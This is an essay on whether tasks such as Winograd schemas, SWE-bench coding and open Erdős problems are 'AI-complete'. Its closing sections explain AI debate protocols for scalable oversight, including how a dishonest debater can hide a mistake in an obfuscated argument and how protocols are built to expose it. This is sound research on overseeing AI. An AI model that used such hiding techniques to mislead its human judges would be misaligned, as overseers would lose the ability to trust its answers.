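In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve with word associations. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic", since only the pills can be carcinogenic. They also rejected a pair about a racecar passing a school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of English text would not help much.

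They saw this as an improvement on the Turing test. A machine would not have to pretend to be a person and could not use jokes or evasions to avoid answering, and the test would not need expert judges. Fifty questions would be enough to rule out guessing and would take a person about 25 minutes.

Levesque and colleagues thought a system would need commonsense knowledge of space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life to pass the Winograd Schema Challenge. They called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words "feared" and "advocated" could reverse the answer in Winograd's example. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would very probably be thinking in the full sense, but they settled for the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

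### How the challenge fell

Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report that six systems entered the first contest, in 2016, and none got past the first round. According to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best scored 58%, so the organisers awarded no prize. That score is hardly better than chance. On a test of 50 questions, someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 right (58%) about one time in six.

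Three years later, AI systems had defeated the challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the dates and scores. WSC273 is a standard collection of 273 of the sentences, and WNLI is a version of the task that became part of GLUE, a widely used set of language tests.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First contest | Best score 58% |
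| 2018 | WNLI | No better than always giving the most common answer |
| May 2019 | WSC273 | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | WSC273 | 90.1% |

The successful systems were language models. Their developers first trained them on large amounts of ordinary text, then trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on examples of the particular task. One way to use such a model is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities of the resulting sentences. A model that has learned enough will assign a higher probability to "because the trophy is too big" than to "because the suitcase is too big".

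An accuracy of 90.1% fell slightly short of the original standard. Levesque and colleagues had asked for near-human accuracy, which they presumed would be close to 100%, and the system got 27 of the 273 sentences wrong. A stricter test would require it to get both sentences of a pair right. If the errors were independent, a system with 90.1% accuracy would do so for only 81% of pairs. But random guessing would do so for only 25%, so the system had clearly learned something about the words that matter.

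Several researchers had expected the challenge to be solved without much progress on common sense. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would lead to clever brute-force techniques for one narrow type of sentence but no understanding. Ed Hovy said that year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, later built the first system that did much better than chance. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should also have to explain their answers.

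Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the challenge, concluded that these critics were right. In their view, solving Winograd schemas is not a substitute for the ability to reason with common sense, "let alone for intelligence".

The scores alone do not prove this, because they are compatible both with a system that exploits statistical patterns and has no common sense and with one that picked up some common sense by reading. Levesque and colleagues had said they did not mind if statistical methods over large collections of text worked better, including methods that gathered commonsense knowledge that way. Telling the two kinds of system apart would require testing the same knowledge in another form. A system that knows why the trophy doesn't fit should also be able to say whether a smaller trophy would fit, or whether a larger suitcase would help. Ortiz's request for explanations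 is a test of this kind, although a system could also learn to produce plausible explanations.

The defeat is much stronger evidence against the original claim about the task, which was that success would indicate thinking in general. The winning systems could pick the right noun without being able to do most of what people do.

### What the schemas left out

The challenge covered less common sense than its designers had hoped, partly because good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the published ones in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. English has rules about pronouns that have little to do with knowledge of the world. "Her children are in elementary school" can follow "Ann has no children, but Barbara has two sons". If Barbara comes first and Ann second, the same continuation sounds wrong, because "her" seems to mean Ann. A situation that requires interesting reasoning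 may therefore be impossible to express in a natural sentence.

The sentences also depend on culture. In one schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie now acts as though it never happened, and the question is who is ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this schema may work less well in countries where college is nearly free.

The published collection is also a poor test of newer models. The schemas have been on the web for years, and hundreds of articles have quoted the trophy example, so a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 but never published them. A high score on those would be better evidence, though only about sentences of this type.

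### Programming

Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that no program could do programming assignments outside strictly restricted domains. His definition of these assignments includes unstated requirements. For instance, a student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program knows that it should not take an hour to move.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the most prominent test of whether machines can do practical programming. It has 500 problems from real software projects, and human programmers had already solved all 500. The system receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code to address it. Automated tests then check whether the change works.

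In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes the findings in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), as does The Decoder in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

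The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests could therefore score as low as 83.6%. A model that scored 90% would have passed at least 32 of those 82, perhaps by luck or because it remembered the accepted solution. The total score does not show how much faulty tests lowered it or how much familiarity with the problems raised it.

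Yampolskiy's definition helps explain why such tests are hard to write. A good test should enforce unstated requirements that a competent programmer would infer, such as reasonable speed, but not those that only the person who wrote the accepted solution could know, such as the name of an internal function. Telling the two apart takes a programmer's judgement. The benchmark also leaves out much of a programmer's job, including finding out what users need and deciding whether a feature is worth building.

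### Restricted versions

Groppe and Jain wrote in 2024 that current systems could solve only restricted versions of AI-complete problems, and did so without any commonsense knowledge. They give the example of translation, which they say no task-specific algorithm could do because it involves processing both languages, reasoning, knowledge, an understanding of context and social intelligence.

Like Shapiro's argument about robots, this one has the reduction backwards. It also doesn't show that a program built only for translation must fail, since such a program might contain just as much reasoning and knowledge as translation needs.

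The claim about restricted versions is better supported. ImageNet requires a program to name an object rather than interpret a scene. Early tests of question answering were even more restricted. Šekrst describes work from 2015 in which programs answered questions about simple stories by combining a few facts. For example, if John picks up a ball and then walks to the kitchen, the ball is in the kitchen. The best systems scored over 95% on most of these tasks but could not handle questions that depended on more than two facts.

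However, every test is a restricted version of a broader problem, so a critic can always say that the real problem remains unsolved. People solve restricted versions too; an excellent translator between English and French, for example, may know no Basque. The critic's claim is informative only if the critic specifies in advance what the unrestricted problem is and how well people do on it.

Pronouns show the difference clearly. In "Ann wins the bet if this contract is valid. Otherwise, Bella wins. She won," a reader has to decide whether the contract is valid to know who "she" is. Any other yes-or-no question could replace the one about the contract. Kocijan and colleagues mention that Cozman and Munhoz similarly wrote logic puzzles as Winograd schemas in 2020, but Kocijan and colleagues doubt that anything is gained by it.

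The conversion contributes to the theory of AI-completeness by showing that resolving pronouns in arbitrary text is at least as hard as answering any yes-or-no question that people can answer. Natural sentences about trophies and suitcases are a small and much easier part of that problem, and the systems of 2019 solved most of that part. No one has shown that the challenge was AI-complete, and machines had solved only a restricted version of pronoun resolution.

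### Converting one task into another

An experiment based on the definition of AI-complete would be more informative than another benchmark. If a task is AI-complete, a system that does it should also be able to do other human tasks once a program that uses little computation converts them into that task. A researcher could take a system that does only one task, write a program that converts a second task into the first, and measure how well the combination does the second. To check that the conversion program is not solving the second task itself, the researcher could replace the system with one that gives random answers and confirm that the score drops.

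Translation passes this test for many Winograd schemas. As with the piano that would not go through the door, the French pronoun gives the answer. *Trophée* (trophy) is masculine and *valise* (suitcase) is feminine, so a correct translation uses *il* if the trophy is too big and *elle* if the suitcase is too small. The conversion program only has to send the sentence to the translator and check the pronoun.

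According to New York University's notes on the schemas, Winograd noticed this connection himself and remarked that a French translator would have to work out who "they" are. In his 1970 thesis, the people refused a permit were women, so the French pronoun would be *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the women. In the 1972 version they are demonstrators, and the usual French word for demonstrators is masculine, so the pronoun is *ils* either way and doesn't show who "they" are.

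A slightly more elaborate conversion works for sentences about individuals. One schema reads "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given." French uses *elle* for either woman, so a program could replace Joan with "the women", Susan with "the men" and "she" with "they". If the French translation then uses *ils*, the men gave the help, so the answer is Susan. The program could also swap the men and the women and translate again, to check that the translator was not relying on a stereotype.

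This method does not always work, because some translations avoid the pronoun and some pairs of nouns have the same gender. In the schema about a large ball that crashes through a table, the German pronoun does not show which noun it refers to, because *Ball* and *Tisch* are both masculine. Still, the conversions show that good translation requires at least some of the knowledge that Winograd schemas were meant to test.

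Using a system that resolves pronouns to translate is much harder, because the system gives one of two answers and a translation consists of many letters. In principle, a program could spell out the translation by asking the system about Ann and Bella's bets on each letter. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 26 letters or a space, so a sentence of 100 characters would take 500 questions. Even a system that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 500 right less than 1% of the time. The questions would also be very different from the sentences on which the systems of 2019 succeeded, because answering each one would require already knowing the translation.

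A system that only translates is similarly limited outside its task, because it translates questions instead of answering them. It may contain a lot of knowledge about the world, but its output reveals that knowledge only where the target language requires a choice between possible translations.

With a general language model, the conversion is just an instruction. The same model can translate a sentence, identify what a pronoun refers to or write a program, depending on what the user asks. The instruction contains none of the answers, so the model has to produce them. This is good evidence that these systems are becoming more general, but not that translation is AI-complete, because the model's other abilities do not come from converting problems into translation. They come from training on all kinds of text, which also gave it the ability to translate.

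Groppe and Jain's timeline also suggests that AI systems are becoming more general. They describe GPT-3 (2020) as far from AGI but too advanced to count as narrow AI, and GPT-4 (2023) as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They also mention Gato, a 2022 model that could do more than 600 tasks. But their editorial's definition of "AI-complete" contrasts only narrow and general systems, so it is unclear whether a task counts as AI-complete if a system between the two can do it.

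The number of tasks a model can do is also a poor measure of generality, since developers can train it on each one. Whether a model that does some tasks well can also do related tasks is more informative. The results so far are uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did well on CAPTCHAs overall but much worse on those that require selecting icons in order. If reading distorted words were AI-complete, a model could in principle solve the icon puzzle by converting it into distorted words, but nobody knows how to do that conversion.

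A conversion between tasks could exist even if models perform unevenly across them. Conversions assume a solver that is always right, and models make mistakes. If a conversion required 50 answers from a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all 50 would be right only about 8% of the time. The model could then be close to human level on an AI-complete task and still fail badly at others.

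### Solving a task without understanding it

Šekrst questions whether solving an AI-complete problem would settle whether a machine is intelligent. She distinguishes weak AI, which simulates understanding, from strong AI, which really understands. She writes that a computational solution to an AI-complete problem would certainly count as weak AI, but whether it counted as strong AI would still be open to philosophical interpretation.

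She relies mainly on John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese so well that native speakers take it for one of them. He argued that a computer running it would only be following rules for manipulating symbols and need not understand Chinese. Levesque and colleagues reject the argument. They think it very unlikely that a system without understanding could produce such complex behaviour and still fit inside the universe.

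The dispute matters less for AGI than it may seem, because Šekrst's chapter uses "strong AI" in two senses. The chapter first defines it as a machine's human-like capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI, and later uses it for genuine understanding or mental states. A machine could match people at every task, and so count as an AGI here, whether or not Searle is right about its understanding.

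An efficient solution to an AI-complete problem may also fail to produce AGI for a simpler reason. Completeness guarantees that other problems can be converted into that one, but not that anybody knows how. In the extreme case, if polynomial-time programs can do everything that people can, then even tic-tac-toe is AI-complete by Yampolskiy's definition, and a short program already solves it. That program doesn't help with translation, because all the difficulty lies in finding the conversion.

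Šekrst also argues that strong AI may not require exact solutions to AI-complete problems. She compares them with NP-complete problems, for which people and machines often find good answers without a method guaranteed to find the best one. In experiments, people's routes for the travelling salesman problem were close to the best known, and combining a group's routes produced better ones than most individuals had found. Similarly, finding the best settings for even a three-node neural network is NP-hard, but engineers train enormous networks by accepting settings that are good enough.

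This is a useful correction to the formal theory, which requires a method that works on every instance. People do not translate every sentence correctly or recognise every face, so a machine can match them while also making mistakes. But good approximate answers to one task do not necessarily lead to good answers to another, because errors add up when solving the second task requires many answers to the first.

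### "AGI-hard" as practical advice

Software developers have adopted a looser version of the idea. Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard* (2022) proposes the term to end unproductive arguments about future products. It advises treating any product that needs a solution to an AGI-hard problem as science fiction, unless you also have a plan for building AGI. This advice is modeled on how programmers stop looking for a fast exact method once they learn that a problem is NP-hard.

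The analogy between "AGI-hard" and NP-hard is weaker than it looks, because calling a task "AGI-hard" is a guess rather than a proven result. Even a proof of hardness would not justify abandoning a product. Delivery companies plan routes every day although the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, because a route slightly longer than the shortest one is still useful.

The essay also claims to have derived that AGI-hard problems are equivalent to simulating the world, uploading a mind and replicating a person. Equivalence requires reductions in both directions. The essay argues that a full simulation would solve the physical problems on its list, but concedes that the reverse is "less evident".

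One of the essay's examples is a language tutor that adjusts to the student. The author had tried an app called Quazel, which kept chatting in fluent Chinese when a human tutor would have noticed the learner's difficulty and slowed down. The essay concludes that if understanding other people's minds is AGI-hard, such a tutor is not worth trying to build. Later models can change their manner when told to, as the ones that passed the Turing test did, but that doesn't show that they would notice a struggling student or help one learn. However, a product could ask students how difficult the conversation is and act on the answer without fully understanding other minds.

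Another example is turning a ticket, a short request for a change to software, into working code. The author felt this was AGI-hard but could not say why. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are very similar to tickets. OpenAI's auditors selected 138 of the 500 because models often failed them, which implies models did better on the other 362. Some of that success came from problems the models had seen before, so it is uncertain exactly how well they can do this task, but turning at least some tickets into code does not require AGI.

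The essay's hardest examples are inventing calculus from first principles and deriving relativity. Current models are difficult to test on either, because their training text contains the answers. A fair test of relativity would need a model trained only on what physicists had written before Einstein. These examples also set a much higher standard than the tutor and ticket examples. Almost no human could have derived relativity, so a machine could match ordinary people across every kind of task and still fail this test.

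## What lies beyond the tasks that people can solve?

A machine that can do something no person can do may still be unable to do many things that people can. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic at speeds no person can match, but it cannot hold a conversation. Tasks therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, with those that narrow AI can do at the bottom, those that take human-level intelligence in the middle, and those beyond any person at the top. On such a scale, a machine that could do a task at one level could also do every task below it.

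### Overlapping regions

At the end of his 2012 paper, Yampolskiy drew sets of problems as overlapping regions. One region contains the problems that unaided people can solve, another contains those that the best programs of the time could solve, and a third contains those that animals can solve. A universal intelligence, an agent that outperforms every other agent in every possible environment, could solve the problems in all three regions and others outside them.

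CAPTCHAs rely on tasks that people can solve and machines cannot. Yampolskiy points out that a test could also identify people by what they cannot do. For example, anyone who takes more than a second to multiply two 20-digit numbers is probably a person. He expects such a test to be easy to defeat, because a program can imitate human limitations once somebody has listed them.

He proposes the names "Computer-Complete" and "Animal-Complete" for the classes of problems that computers and animals can solve. "Complete" means something different here than in "AI-complete". A problem is AI-complete if every human-solvable problem reduces to it, whereas Computer-Complete covers everything a computer can do, even adding 2 and 2. The new names are convenient labels for these classes, but they imply nothing about reductions.

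He writes that animals understand natural scenes visually as well as people do, but he also lists vision among the problems that are probably AI-complete. If the first claim is right, understanding natural scenes does not take human-level intelligence, and vision can be AI-complete only in a broader sense, such as one that includes reading a printed page.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, goes further and argues that people are not general intelligences. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that the system is working as advertised, because most people would fail too.

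He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, people are not general, because some agents can learn things that no person can. An AGI in this sense must have the abilities of every possible narrow AI, which makes it equivalent to a superintelligence. This is a far higher standard than the usual meaning of "AGI", which is matching people across most cognitive tasks.

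The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition is very demanding. If one agent can learn to track by smell and another can learn chess, and neither can learn the other's skill, then neither is general, whatever else it can do. Yampolskiy also claims that the debate about how quickly AGI would turn into superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". If AGI is superintelligence by definition, there is no delay between the two, but the definition doesn't determine how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to AGI, which could still be a day or a century.

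He writes that an agent with all the abilities of the machines of 2020 would outperform any single person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. This claim also depends on how we count, because there is no neutral way to average over all possible problems. Multiplying 10-digit numbers, 11-digit numbers and so on gives an endless supply of problems that favour the machine, but we could produce just as many variations on comforting a friend, which would favour the person.

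### Two tasks that break the ladder

Yampolskiy's examples of tasks that only machines can do include recovering a password from the sound of typing and using a light bulb as a microphone. Another is predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. He cites a 2018 program by Poplin and colleagues that did this and also predicted age and whether the person smoked. According to Yampolskiy, people without computers cannot do such things "to any degree" and are unlikely to learn.

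This task doesn't fit on the ladder, because a narrow program can do it, which puts it below human-level intelligence, but no person can, which puts it above. Yampolskiy's 2012 classes give an equally odd result. The task is not an AI problem, because no human oracle can solve it, but it is AI-easy, because a computer can do it quickly without consulting an oracle.

The claim about people is the weak point, because Yampolskiy cites no attempt to teach anyone the skill, and people might be able to acquire an ability that nobody has yet. He suggests proving such limits by showing that even 120 years would be too short for a person to learn the task. Someone who studied one retina every ten seconds, for 16 hours a day, would see about 250 million in that time. If a person needed a billion examples, the task would be out of reach. But people often learn from far fewer examples than programs do,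 so we can't infer how many a person would need from the number a program needs.

The other example is a thought experiment by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and inserts a device that connects the fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. Every signal still arrives, but signals from neighbouring points in the eye no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is certain that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because its wiring depends on neighbouring signals being related.

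Nobody has done this experiment, but the argument is plausible, and it also applies to some machines. The most common type of image-recognition network combines neighbouring points first, so scrambled pictures would handicap it too. A network that connects every point to every other would learn equally well from scrambled and normal pictures, because its structure doesn't depend on which points are neighbours.

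Scrambled vision reduces to ordinary vision. A list of where each fibre goes describes the scrambling device completely, and takes about 20 bits per fibre, or 2.5 megabytes in total. A simple program could use this list to restore the picture, and a person would then recognise what it showed. Yampolskiy lets his human oracles use computers to convert inputs, so the task counts as human-solvable, although the patient cannot do it. Nobody knows a similar conversion for the retina, other than a program that works out the answer itself and prints it.

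An actual experiment shows the same effect of presentation. People are good at finding short round trips through points on a page. But Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that when the goal is the longest trip, people do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest point it has not yet visited.

For a computer, the two problems are nearly the same. Replacing each distance d with M − d, where M is larger than every distance, changes the length of a round trip of n legs from L to nM − L, so the longest trip becomes the shortest. With four towns and M = 10, for example, the length of one trip might change from 25 to 15, and that of another from 14 to 26.

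The conversion does not help a person, because the new distances usually cannot be drawn. If A and B are 1 apart and both are 9 from C, the conversion puts A and B 9 apart and both 1 from C, and no three points on a page have those distances. An easily computed conversion can therefore turn a task that people do well into one that they do badly, so a theory based on reductions cannot order tasks by their difficulty for people.

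### Problems without an algorithm

Some problems are beyond machines as well. No program can solve the halting problem, which is AI-hard under the assumptions set out earlier. People cannot solve it either if a program can compute their answers. That condition is disputed. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that mathematicians' abilities go beyond anything computable.

In *On Super-Turing Computing Power and Hierarchies of Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, Wiedermann (2010) claims that artificial general intelligence systems would surpass Turing machines. He treats them as evolving, interactive and "non-uniform". A non-uniform machine may receive different help for each input length, and that help need not be computable. The extra power comes from this help, so the result does not explain how engineers could build such a system.

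Wiedermann also claims that there is an infinite hierarchy of these systems, each able to solve strictly more problems than the ones before it. This would create a problem for Yampolskiy's definition. Every system in the hierarchy would be unable to solve some problems that a stronger one can, so if learning to solve a problem requires being able to solve it, none of them would be general.

An unsolvable problem can still have many instances that someone can solve. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Given a conjecture, one could write a program that checks every possible Lean proof, shortest first, and stops when it finds one that proves or disproves the conjecture. Whether this program ever stops is an instance of the halting problem. If the conjecture has a proof, the program will eventually stop, but too late to be useful, because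 the number of candidates multiplies with every additional character. A skilled mathematician, or a skilled AI system that does mathematics, can find the proof without that search.

### When a machine solves an open problem

Open problems in mathematics are useful for tracking the boundary of the human-solvable class, because everyone can agree that a problem was unsolved on a given date. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of them into a test. Bloom picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. A person's solution to any of the 68 would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

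An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and proves exactly the statement in question.

Adamczewski and Bloom wanted fixed conditions because companies tend to announce successes but not failures, and seldom disclose how much a result cost or how much people helped. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 and one for $247, and the other four models solved none.

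Epoch AI ran the same model again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. It solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in one attempt out of three. If the chance of solving a problem is one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, but at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. The official score of 3% is based on one cheap attempt, so it doesn't measure the limit of what the model can do.

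According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. That is a quarter of the set, but it is not comparable with Astra's two, because the budgets and numbers of attempts behind the other solutions vary or are unknown. The problems are also not all independent. Three of the conjectures propose different values for the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour, so a proof of any one would disprove the other two.

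These results change the human-solvable class in a way that the definitions do not cover. Suppose a machine proves a conjecture that nobody could settle before. Within days, a mathematician who has studied the proof can settle the conjecture and defend the answer against any objection. HumanBest, the oracle that can do whatever any person can do, can then settle it too. HumanAverage cannot, since most people could not follow the proof.

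So the class grew because people learned something from a machine, though they may not have become better at finding such proofs themselves. A single conjecture also adds very little, because a class in complexity theory contains infinite families of questions. For one yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right, and the only difficulty is knowing which. The class grows much more if people learn a method from the proof and can use it on other problems.

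The proof that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture seems to have had this effect. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in effect that the maximum number of pairs grows as n raised to a power that approaches 1. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians published a paper the same day that verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. For some fixed δ above 0, infinitely many of the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

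In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one of the mathematicians who checked the proof writes that the original was completely valid but that people had significantly improved it. Another says that they lack the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Whether people can follow a proof thus depends on who they are, even among the experts consulted about it.

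The form of a proof also affects whether people can understand it. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but Epoch AI reports that a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading the Lean version would take about 208 days. If a machine produced only that version and nobody condensed it, people would know that the conjecture was false without being able to explain why. They would be relying on the computer for much more than the conversion of inputs and outputs that Yampolskiy allows.

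A definition of "human-solvable" therefore has to specify a date and whether a person must be able to find a proof or only follow one. This difference matters in the retina task because a program that predicts someone's sex gives an answer but no argument, so publishing its predictions does not teach people to make their own.

### Judging what nobody can do

People can often judge work that they could not have done. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of the board game Go, where no human player could tell the program AlphaZero which move to make, but it is easy to determine who has won. Contracts are harder to judge, because whether a contract is sound depends on human judgement of every passage, and having experts read every draft that a machine produces would cost too much.

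In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer, and a person judges only a small piece of the argument. Developers would use the verdicts as rewards in training, so that the systems learn to answer such questions correctly.

The theory represents human judgement as an oracle O, which takes a question and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. O only has to answer narrow questions, such as whether two clauses contradict each other, whereas the oracles in Yampolskiy's theory have to solve whole problems. Complexity classes describe what a program can establish by querying O.

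One of these classes is NTIME^O(T). A yes-or-no problem belongs to it if there is a checking program that takes at most T steps, can put questions to O, and accepts some proof of length at most T exactly when the answer is yes. If T is a polynomial in the length of the input, this is the class NP with human judgement added.

The class includes every AI-easy yes-or-no problem that a program can solve by consulting O, because the checking program can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. It may be much larger, since it also includes problems whose proofs people could check but never find. This comparison follows from the two definitions, though it appears in neither line of research.

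Checking a proof can still take far too many human judgements. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and the question is whether any two contradict each other. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 499,500 pairs would need about 4,160 hours, or two years of full-time work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce this to one pair. Debater A claims that the contract is consistent and writes out the whole check, with an answer for every pair. Debater B names one step it considers wrong, and the person judges only that step. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be false, and B can win by pointing to it, which B cannot do if every step is correct.

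Their theorem covers any problem that a program can solve in T steps with access to O. Each debater does O(T log T) work, and the person answers O(1) questions, a number that doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The judge's side also does a little checking, which grows with the length of one question and the logarithm of T. The result requires the judge to be able to question separate copies of the debaters, so that they cannot adjust their answers. A further theorem extends the result to problems whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time with access to O, provided that the honest debater has found a proof.

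### When people's answers vary

All this assumes that O always answers a given question the same way. People do not, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat O as random, with some probability of answering yes to each question. Debater A must state that probability. In their example, A is a model that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because the study's method is flawed, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that the study is clearly flawed. If B objects, a sample of people judge the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

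The number of human answers is now O(K²), where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to human judgement. If the probability of a yes changes by at most ε on every question, the probability of the program's final answer can change by at most Kε. The number of answers does not grow with T as long as K does not.

The contract shows how restrictive this is. A single wrong "contradiction" among 499,500 pairs changes the conclusion, so tiny changes in every judgement can add up to give a K of about 499,500. K² is then about 250 billion, which is far worse than having someone read every pair. There is a saving only for programs whose conclusions depend on fewer individual judgements.

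The fixed number can also be very large. In the printed version of the protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. The number is this large partly because the proof uses cautious estimates, but also because the protocol has to measure people's opinion to within 1/600. An ordinary poll with that margin of error would need about 350,000 respondents. The paper also includes a computer-checked version of the theorem with different constants. In both versions, the theorem describes how the required effort grows and does not give a practical procedure.

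### Arguments that hide the mistake

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the complete argument, which may be too long even for a machine. In the original proposal, the debaters break a claim into parts, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until a person can judge what is left. This debate is much shorter, but it lets a dishonest debater hide a mistake where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes, who described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, encountered it in actual debates.

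*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose that x is the product of two unknown primes of 200 digits each, and A claims that x is prime. A standard test quickly shows B that this is false. A then divides the numbers between 1 and 10²⁰⁰ into ten equal intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. B has to choose an interval to dispute, A divides that one into ten, and so on for 200 rounds. One number is then left, and anyone with a computer can check whether it divides x. B wins only if it chooses an interval with a factor in every round. It would succeed by guessing about twice in 10²⁰⁰ debates, and nobody knows a method that would find such factors in a reasonable time.

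In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks the claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each part, so he no longer has to find the mistake. Alice then has to choose a part where Bob's estimate is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of the error, which is measured first by comparing Bob's estimates from one round to the next and finally by comparing them with human judgement.

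In a simplified version of the prime example, with only one factor to find, Bob gives each interval a 10% chance of containing it. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so any interval she chooses is probably empty, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too high. In the next round, Bob gives each smaller interval a 1% chance and the error shrinks to one point, so Alice gains almost nothing from hiding the factor.

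The theorem applies to problems for which both yes and no answers have proofs that a program can check with O. If Alice gives false answers, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can keep her average reward low. An honest Alice can secure a certain minimum reward, but only if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the paper's earlier definition of stability that invalidated its main theorem.

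Mathematical proofs fail this condition, because one false step can ruin a proof. If a proof has 100 steps, Bob can assign each a 1% chance of being wrong, and together these small doubts may be enough to reject the whole proof. Alice could then lose even though she is honest and her proof is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program such as Lean check mathematical claims and using debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

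The amount of work Bob must do is another obstacle. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten parts and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 parts.

### An example with 99 papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Without estimating anything, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks one of its parts at random and disputes that.

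Suppose we ask whether a majority of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and at most 49 do, so the correct answer is no. Alice says yes and marks the papers she claims support it. The more papers she marks, the more of those marks must be false.

| Papers Alice marks as supportive | Minimum number marked falsely | Chance that one random pick finds a false one | Sensitivity ρ |
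|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

If Alice marks 66, Bob picks one at random and catches her about a quarter of the time, without needing to know which papers she has misrepresented. After ten independent picks, she has a 5% chance of escaping. If she marks 50, Bob would have to examine all of them to be sure. The protocol avoids this by limiting ρ to, say, 4, and Alice loses at once if she exceeds that limit.

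In general, ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues use to work out how often Bob should pick each part. He then has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part. Over d rounds, his chance of following a false claim to the end is at least 1/ρ^d.

Suppose each paper's support rests on 99 further claims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more. After three rounds, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice marks 66 at every stage, one debate exposes her with probability (17/66)³, or about 1 in 59. Repeating the debate 174 times, with one human judgement each time, raises the probability of exposing her to 95%.

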